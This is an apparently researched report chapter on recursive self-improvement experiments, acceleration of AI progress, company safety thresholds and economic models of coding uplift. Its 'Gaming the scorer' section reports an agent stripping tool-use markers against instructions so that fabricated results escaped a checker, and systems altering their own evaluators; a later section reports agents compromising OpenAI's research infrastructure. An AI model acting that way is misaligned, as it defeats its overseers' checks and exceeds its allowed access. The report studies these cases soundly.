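In the tests above, agents improved programs and models that people gave them. Several research teams have instead had an agent improve its own code, or the process that trains its own model, over many rounds. These loops are tiny compared with the work of an AI company, but researchers can measure whether the improved system is better at making improvements than the original was, which would be very hard to do for a whole company.

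### The basic loop

Almost all of these experiments use the same algorithm:

1. Start with a working system and a way of scoring it.
2. Have a model propose a change to the system's code, instructions or training data.
3. Run the changed version on a set of tasks and score the results.
4. Keep the change if the score went up, and return to step 2.

People usually set the goal, the scorer and the rule for deciding which changes to keep, and these stay fixed during the experiment. In most experiments the model's weights also stay fixed, so the system can change only its harness.

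A rising score inside such a loop is weak evidence of progress, because luck alone will produce one. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how often a loop would accept a change if every proposal were useless and the scores contained random errors. The first proposal would have a one-in-two chance of getting the highest score so far, the second a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 99 proposals, the loop would accept an average of 4.2 changes. Real progress therefore has to be measured on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

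### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system, DGM, starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, DGM picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A separate model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the parent then writes into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

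After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, compared with 20% for the original. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest version, DGM reached only 23%.

On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The scores are now dated. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system, with a newer model, that solved 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset.

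To measure how much self-improvement contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. This version reached 39% on SWE-bench and 28% on Polyglot. So about three-fifths of the gain (19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot) came from ordinary search by an unchanging agent. The remaining gain suggests that better coding tools helped the agents write further improvements.

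DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because both are coding tasks, but Chen and colleagues later reported that an agent's own score can diverge from how well its descendants do. A successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descent to guide its search, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite the procedure for generating changes, which DGM kept partly fixed.

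### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is closer to company practice because it has improved the training of the models it runs on. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database that the system draws on for its next attempts. Getting the evaluator right can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

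Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic calculation on the chips, in this case matrix multiplication. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that this kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time.

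Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve would need about 69 savings of 1% to halve the training time, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. A 1% saving on a frontier training run is still worth a lot of money, but it creates only a very weak feedback loop, because finishing training 1% sooner doesn't make the next Gemini noticeably better at optimising kernels.

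### AIDE²

Weco AI's AIDE² tries to improve an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve code for a set of tasks within a fixed budget, so it can't score higher just by spending more. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the rewrite if the results improve on data that the research agent never sees.

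The main run took eight days without human involvement. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the loop accepted seven. Two further runs accepted two and four, so the average was 4.3, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues' formula predicts for 99 useless proposals. The match is partly a coincidence, since some of the proposals crashed and the formula makes simple assumptions about errors, but it shows that the number of accepted rewrites proves very little. The results on four benchmarks that the loop never used are much better evidence:

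| Benchmark (higher is better) | Original agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The last column shows Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work. The final AIDE² agent matched or beat it on every task, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the loop. Some of this progress was probably rediscovery of earlier work, since the original agent was a pared-down version of an earlier Weco product. The gains also came early, and only the ALE-Bench score rose by much between steps 47 and 85.

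The rewrites were sensible engineering. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget covers more attempts. Some additions had no effect. For example, one new rule for choosing between solutions never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it.

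Throughout the eight-day main run, Weco's human-built agent ran the outer loop. Each rewrite built on the previous one, but the improved agents never did any of the improving, so the run was "recursive" only in a limited sense. It shows that an AI system can improve a research agent, but not whether the improved agent is better at improving agents.

### A test of recursive gain

Answering that question requires a separate experiment, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers give the original improver and the improved one identical copies of a third system and the same budget, then compare the results on tasks that neither improver has used. If the improved improver produces the better result, there has been a recursive gain.

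A single run, however long, can't show whether the improver is getting better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose the old and new improvers would each add 10 points to system A and 80 points to system B. If the run uses the old improver on A and the new one on B, the gains grow eightfold even though the two improvers are equally good. Conversely, as a system approaches the best possible score, its gains shrink even if the improver is getting better.

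Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. Three of the four had favourable results. The fourth had mixed results. It tested STOP, a 2023 system in which a program for improving code improves itself. The later version of STOP was better than the earlier one when it ran on GPT-4, but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. One of the favourable studies, MASS, reported gains in scores given by AI judges, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

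Srikanth and colleagues ran their own version, which they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, starting both from the same code. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent seemed to reach its score in about half as many steps, but they consider the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive. They also didn't test the original pared-down agent in the outer loop. It may well have done worse than the step-47 agent, which would have been evidence of a recursive gain even if the step-47 agent didn't beat Weco's best product.

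### A system that passed

The clearest example is MetaRSI, which can fine-tune a model's weights as well as edit its harness. It can also generate training data, and it chooses the order of these steps. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, applied it to a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also played every AI role in the loop. With the same budget each time, generating data alone raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.8 points, fine-tuning alone by 3.9 and harness edits alone by 6.6. Used together, they raised it by 10.9 points.

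After each round, another agent rewrites the instructions by which MetaRSI diagnoses failures and chooses what to change. To test whether this helped, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the system that the first round produced. Averaged over five repetitions, MetaRSI added 4.9 points to one copy using the original instructions and 7.2 points to the other using the rewritten ones, or about 1.5 times as much.

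At least one study has passed the test, though in a limited sense. Only a set of instructions improved, while the agent that rewrote them stayed fixed, and all four benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. In July 2026, two months before this result, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) stated that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. That may still be true of products, since MetaRSI is a research system.

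Passing the test also doesn't mean that progress accelerates. MetaRSI gained 10.9 points in the first round, 7.2 in the second and only 1.4 in the fifth. The original improver would have gained 4.9 points in the second round, so the new one would have had to be 2.2 times as good to match the first round's gain. The improver did get better at finding improvements, but not fast enough to make up for how much harder they became to find.

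### Improving how a model learns

Most of these loops don't change the training process, although lasting improvements in models would have to come from there. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve that process. An agent gets a research project with a working training algorithm and has four hours to write a better one and 12 hours to run it, without seeing the final evaluation. A score of 0.1 matches the existing algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible. Across ten projects and 29 configurations of six AI systems, the average score was 0.166. The best system scored 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to the best possible score.

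Agents often avoided the hard part of the task, which was changing how the model learns. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning method untouched. These averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the rest. Setting the agents to reason for longer raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Even then, the agents mostly arrived at a competent standard method.

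*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the model, the harness or the improver gets better, and it counts AI4AI-Bench as a test of the improver. No agent in AI4AI-Bench goes on to run on a model trained with its new algorithm, so the benchmark doesn't close a loop. The classification is still reasonable, because an agent that could reliably invent better training algorithms could improve its own successors.

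### Why the gains run out

MetaRSI's shrinking gains are typical. Chen and colleagues describe a system for reading heart recordings in which three successive rounds added 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside benchmarks. On another benchmark, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a worse score.

When Tan and colleagues ran the loop on six frontier models, changing only the harness, the average score on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 80.0 by 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points in successive rounds. The gains shrank partly because scores can't exceed 100%, but each round also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining failures (37%, then 22%, then 12%). The tasks left at the end are presumably the hardest, and a better harness may not help with them.

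Tan and colleagues argue that a loop which learns only from its own model is a "closed amplifier" that can make better use of the model's existing abilities but has to get new knowledge from outside, for example from experiments, documents or experts. Zhang and colleagues similarly regard the frozen model as DGM's main limit and suggest letting future versions retrain it. If they are right, these plateaus are weak evidence about progress at AI companies, which regularly train new models on new data with more compute. But much of that progress would then come from the data and compute, so self-improvement would not account for all of it.

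### Gaming the scorer

Any loop that keeps the highest-scoring agents will also keep agents that cheat successfully. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used DGM to stop a model from falsely claiming to have used its tools. The software added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool, and a checker treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign that it had made up the result. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, against instructions, which left the model able to make up results without the checker detecting them.

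The checker's code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Another agent in the same run made progress without cheating but scored 1.67 out of 2, lower than the agent that cheated, so a company that looked only at scores would have chosen the cheating agent.

AIDE² gives some reason for optimism. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often its agents wrote chip code that looked fast in an isolated test but crashed or lost at least half of the gain in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the loop never selected for a lower rate. The loop had added safeguards, such as a reminder to the model that hidden data would decide the score. These may explain the drop, but the measurements don't show which rewrites caused it. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring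 script when it could have exploited the fault, though it is still a little worrying that a rewrite could affect the scoring at all.

The problem gets worse if the system can change its own standards. Wang and colleagues, whose survey Chen and colleagues summarise, divide self-improving systems into five levels by what they change, from their outputs at the lowest level to their own evaluation criteria at the highest. Each level needs its own outside checks. In 14 of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census, the system changed its own evaluator or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside standard for doing so. In a separate self-play experiment, the model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so using a different AI judge isn't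 always enough.

### How far the gains transfer

Even genuine gains can be specific to the tasks that produced them. Another descendant of DGM, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its accuracy by 42 points on the tasks it evolved on but by only 10 and 13 points on two other coding benchmarks. AIDE²'s success at weather forecasting is the best counterexample, though this is only one task. Srikanth and colleagues chose varied tasks for the loop so that it would favour general methods over task-specific tricks.

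Improvements to a harness also have to carry over to new models, and DGM's results on this are mixed. The harness it evolved for SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. The one for Polyglot, evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present both as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point hardly supports this. An AI company replaces its models every few months, so it would have to rediscover many of the improvements that carry over poorly.

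## Release dates, capability trends and pauses: is development faster?

The release dates of AI companies' models are public, as are many of the models' test scores. These are outcomes of development, unlike code, agent hours or experiments, so they show more directly whether development has sped up. The table lists some of the main releases since 2024.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
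| 2024 | Claude Opus 3 (March) | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) |
| 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.5 (November) | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Opus 5.5 (September), Mythos 5.2 (November) | GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (by November) | Gemini 4 Argon (by November) |

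### What release dates can show

Releases have become more frequent. Anthropic took over 14 months to get from Opus 3 to Opus 4, six more to reach Opus 4.5 and less than three to reach Opus 4.6. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but 13 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

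But some releases take far more work than others. A company has to repeat the expensive pretraining stage to make a new base model, but it can make an update more quickly and cheaply by giving further training to a base model it already has. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came only three months after GPT-5, and its name suggests an update. Outsiders often have to guess which kind a release is, because companies rarely say and can number their models however they like.

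One base model can also appear under several names. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress includes two unreleased models with the same dates as public ones. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) infers that each unreleased model and its public counterpart come from the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current trend.

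Companies can also release models more often without making faster progress. If a company's models gain 12 points a year on some test, it can release two models that each gain six points or six that each gain two. Similarly, two teams working in parallel that each need a year to build a model will together release one every six months if they start six months apart, though neither team is working faster. The time from the start of a project to its release would be a better measure, but companies seldom publish it. Release dates can also lag behind progress, because companies may use a finished model internally before customers get it.

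### Time horizons

A better question is therefore how much models improve per year. The best-known measure is METR's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. If a model completes most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and few of the longer ones, its horizon is four hours, even if the model itself needs only minutes.

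According to Anthropic, the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, so progress on this measure is about 1.75 times as fast as before. Annual growth has risen from about 3.3-fold to about eightfold.

The three Claude models that Anthropic uses to illustrate the trend don't show an acceleration. The horizon rose from about four minutes for Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. It doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, though three uncertain data points are too few to establish a slowdown. But the rapid growth of the first year came before Anthropic released Claude Code, when Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code, so coding agents probably had little to do with it.

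Estimates of individual models' time horizons are also very imprecise. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* describes the rise from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 as a doubling in three months, the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes, which is below the GPT-5 estimate, to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two results are therefore weak evidence of any improvement, let alone of a change in the trend.

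The problem gets worse as models improve. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledges. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, so a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

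Performance on real work may also be improving more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside those companies, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, both horizons would double equally often, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

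This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do 16-hour jobs at an AI company. It is a less convincing measure of growth, because OpenAI's researchers may give agents messier work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

### How to find a break in a trend

An index that combines many tests is less likely than a single test to run out of hard tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, which puts models on a single scale even if they were evaluated on different tests. Anthropic's version, AECI, includes unreleased models. OpenAI's November report lists lines of code, experiments and an "OpenAI ECI" as outputs of its research, and only the last of these measures how good the models are.

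To test whether progress has sped up, researchers generally do the following:

1. They plot models' scores against their dates, often keeping only the models that were the best so far.
2. They fit one straight line to all the points.
3. They fit a second version in which the slope can change at some date.
4. They check whether the second version fits better by more than its extra flexibility would explain. If it does, the later slope divided by the earlier one is the estimated acceleration.

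Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty, since other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

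The result depends heavily on which models are included in the analysis. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with one large jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The current AECI trend is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. A company that gained its usual 15 points plus another 14 from a single much larger model would also end the year 29 points up. Without a similar jump the next year, its progress would fall back to 15 points.

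A jump alone can't easily explain the results, because the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. There may have been both a jump and a steeper trend. Allowing for both lowered dprkay's estimate of the new slope to 1.63 times the old one. According to Mowshowitz, adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to METR's 1.9.

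Any such estimate also depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5% in successive years, its annual gain halves from 25 percentage points to 12.5, but its failure rate also halves each year, which looks like steady progress. A statistical test can detect a change in an index's slope without showing that the index has the right units.

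### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, then on that guess AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one.

The most obvious rival explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic bought more computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR could examine Anthropic's internal compute figures, so its judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's. Compute could still have contributed in other ways, because companies also use it for experiments.

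A new training method is harder to rule out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024 and rely on large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that three measures of capability accelerated around the time they arrived. A single straight line best fit a fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If the method mainly improves the skills that companies train with it, an index that tests those skills will exaggerate how much overall progress has sped up. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

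*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, applies this explanation to Anthropic. Each company's models have sped up once, to about twice their previous rate of improvement, OpenAI's in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

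METR's estimated acceleration since October 2025 is only 1.4 for all developers together. That fits this account quite well, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already have made the baseline steeper. METR offers two other interpretations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Anthropic partly agrees with nostalgebraist. In its August risk report, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration at first. Both explanations may be right if a new training method started the acceleration and AI's help then kept it going as the easiest gains ran out.

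If the speed-up was a one-time gain from reasoning training, progress should hold at the faster rate or slow as companies exhaust the method. If it came from growing help from AI, progress should speed up further. OpenAI already had its reasoning speed-up in 2024, so a second one there in 2026 would be stronger evidence of AI's help than Anthropic's first.

The public can't check METR's reasons for favouring AI, because Anthropic redacted them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR is independent in that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), though it accepts free model use from the companies. Its 80% is therefore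 worth taking seriously as an informed guess rather than as a measurement.

### The thresholds companies watch

According to Zinner, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research that can be reached in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. Anthropic compares the pace with both the fastest from before AI contributed much and what it would now expect without AI's help. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

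When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it thought its development had sped up by well under twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report still put the speed-up below twofold, but with less confidence, partly because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. Brinsa adds that in the private version of the report, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had reached a twofold speed-up by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

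Anthropic's position then changed within a few weeks. Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. Zinner, who compared the filings, found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything it had observed in current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

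The policy allows this because Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling. The rule is sensible because benchmark scores are available only after the research behind a model has finished, so a company that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in the November filings that it had done so before. But a determination that rests on expectations is a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The determination is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it adds little to METR's estimate as evidence that progress has already doubled.

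OpenAI's equivalent threshold is higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the "critical" level of self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could double its pace, as Anthropic may have done, and still be far from a fivefold speed-up. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, but gives no number. The three companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data.

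Reaching Anthropic's threshold commits the company mainly to closer monitoring. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", it intends to record critical development work and use AI to look for concerning behavior by people and AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and regular risk reports with external review. None of these measures limits how fast Anthropic may develop AI. The policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

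### What happened when OpenAI restricted training

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence of how much safety measures slow development. They resemble a natural experiment because security problems, rather than OpenAI's research plans, determined when they began. OpenAI's September report describes two rounds of restrictions.

The first began on 20 July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service, which provides isolated environments for training, and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new rules. Some training of Astra-class models continued, but most of what ran before 7 August, measured by chips, was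 meant to test the safety and security improvements.

The second round affected only one class of models. On 7 August, OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the Astra class lost a further 59.2% of its chips, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of Astra's loss.

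These percentages are consistent because the other models had more chips to begin with. They imply that, of every 1,000 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, about 255 were used for Astra-class models before 7 August and 745 for others. A week later the numbers were about 104 and 873, a total of about 977. The restriction removed more than half of the Astra-class models' chips but reduced overall use by only about 2%.

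OpenAI concludes that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra, and its staff have told it the same. Some of the 17.2% could instead be recovery from July, since teams were still adapting to the hardened environment and might have used the other models more anyway. One week of data and no comparison group are not enough to separate the two explanations. The figures also cover only certain reinforcement learning workloads, so they don't show what happened to pretraining.

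The restriction presumably left OpenAI using the chips for work it valued less, since it could have given them to other models before 7 August and had chosen to use them on Astra. But the new work may still have contributed to later models. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, which suggests that research continued at a high rate.

The two rounds suggest that the scope of a safety measure matters more than its strictness. Closing a service that much of the company's training depended on reduced total compute use, at least for a while, whereas restricting one class of models mostly moved the compute elsewhere. A company or regulator that wanted to slow capability progress would therefore have to limit total compute or the kinds of research it can be used for. OpenAI similarly concludes that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute that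 new controls free up.

Neither round delayed the next release for long. GPT-6 Astra came out 45 days after the July shutdown and less than four weeks after the August restrictions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have come out otherwise, but even a full two-week delay from the pause would be under 4% of the 13 months since GPT-5.

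## Economic models of how much faster coding speeds up research

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures may be compatible because code is only one part of research, which is itself only one source of progress. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. One such function can link code to what a researcher achieves, and another can link researchers to AI progress.

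### Amdahl's law

The simplest model assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Amdahl's law then gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original working time spent coding, and s is how many times as fast coding has become. Suppose a researcher codes for four hours a day and spends four on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes 8 times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 hours, so the researcher gets 8 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 1.78 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

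The law fits a project that needs a known amount of code, like the translation of Bun. It fits research less well, because people ask for more code when code is faster to produce, as the Cowork team did with its candidate designs.

If researchers kept the proportions fixed, their code output would grow no faster than the rest of their work, so it could at most double. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise, so either its engineers have changed the mix of their work or much of the extra code is of little use to them.

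### Kwa's estimate

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa mostly assumed the former and asked what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift. The note starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, the most common production function in economics:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β (beta) is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and N stays the same, researcher uplift U is

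U = M^β

If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code multiplies the value of research by U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. Each of the three doublings raises that value by about 41%.

Keeping N the same means assuming that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 3.2.

The result depends heavily on β. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, uplift is 2, and if it took 70%, uplift is 4.3. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable, and acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Anthropic could probably narrow the range considerably by asking long-serving staff how they spent their time in 2024.

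### How easily code can replace other work

Code and other research work might be complements, like left and right shoes, or substitutes, like butter and margarine. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 the proportions are strictly fixed, at σ = 1 the function is Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. The general form is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

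Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If researchers always divide their time in the most productive way, uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where g is how many times as fast coding has become per hour. Setting σ to 0 turns this into Amdahl's law. Outsiders can't observe g, but Kwa shows that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). For any given σ, it is therefore possible to work out what coding speed would have led researchers to produce eight times the code, and what their uplift would then be.

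| σ | Coding speed needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other things. If code is a good substitute, they would readily switch to coding, so a much smaller gain in speed would explain the same output.

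The cancellation is specific to numbers near 8. For values of σ near 1, Kwa finds that the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M equals e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is 0.08, so a wrong guess about σ has little effect on the result.

Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least 0.5. If σ were lower, coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast, and Anthropic's engineers would have to spend less than 17% of their time on it. The argument is reasonable but depends on what counts as coding. An engineer who spends the day giving agents instructions and reading their reports could count nearly all of that time as coding or hardly any of it.

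### Code output and coding speed

Code output is coding speed multiplied by time spent coding, so an eightfold increase in output means coding is eight times as fast only if people spend as long on it as before. If Anthropic had reported only that coding was eight times as fast, uplift would be 1.78 with fixed proportions, 2.2 at σ = 0.5, 2.8 at σ = 1 and 4.5 at σ = 2. The transcript analysis by METR (2026) measured speed, so it leaves open a much wider range of uplift than a measure of output would.

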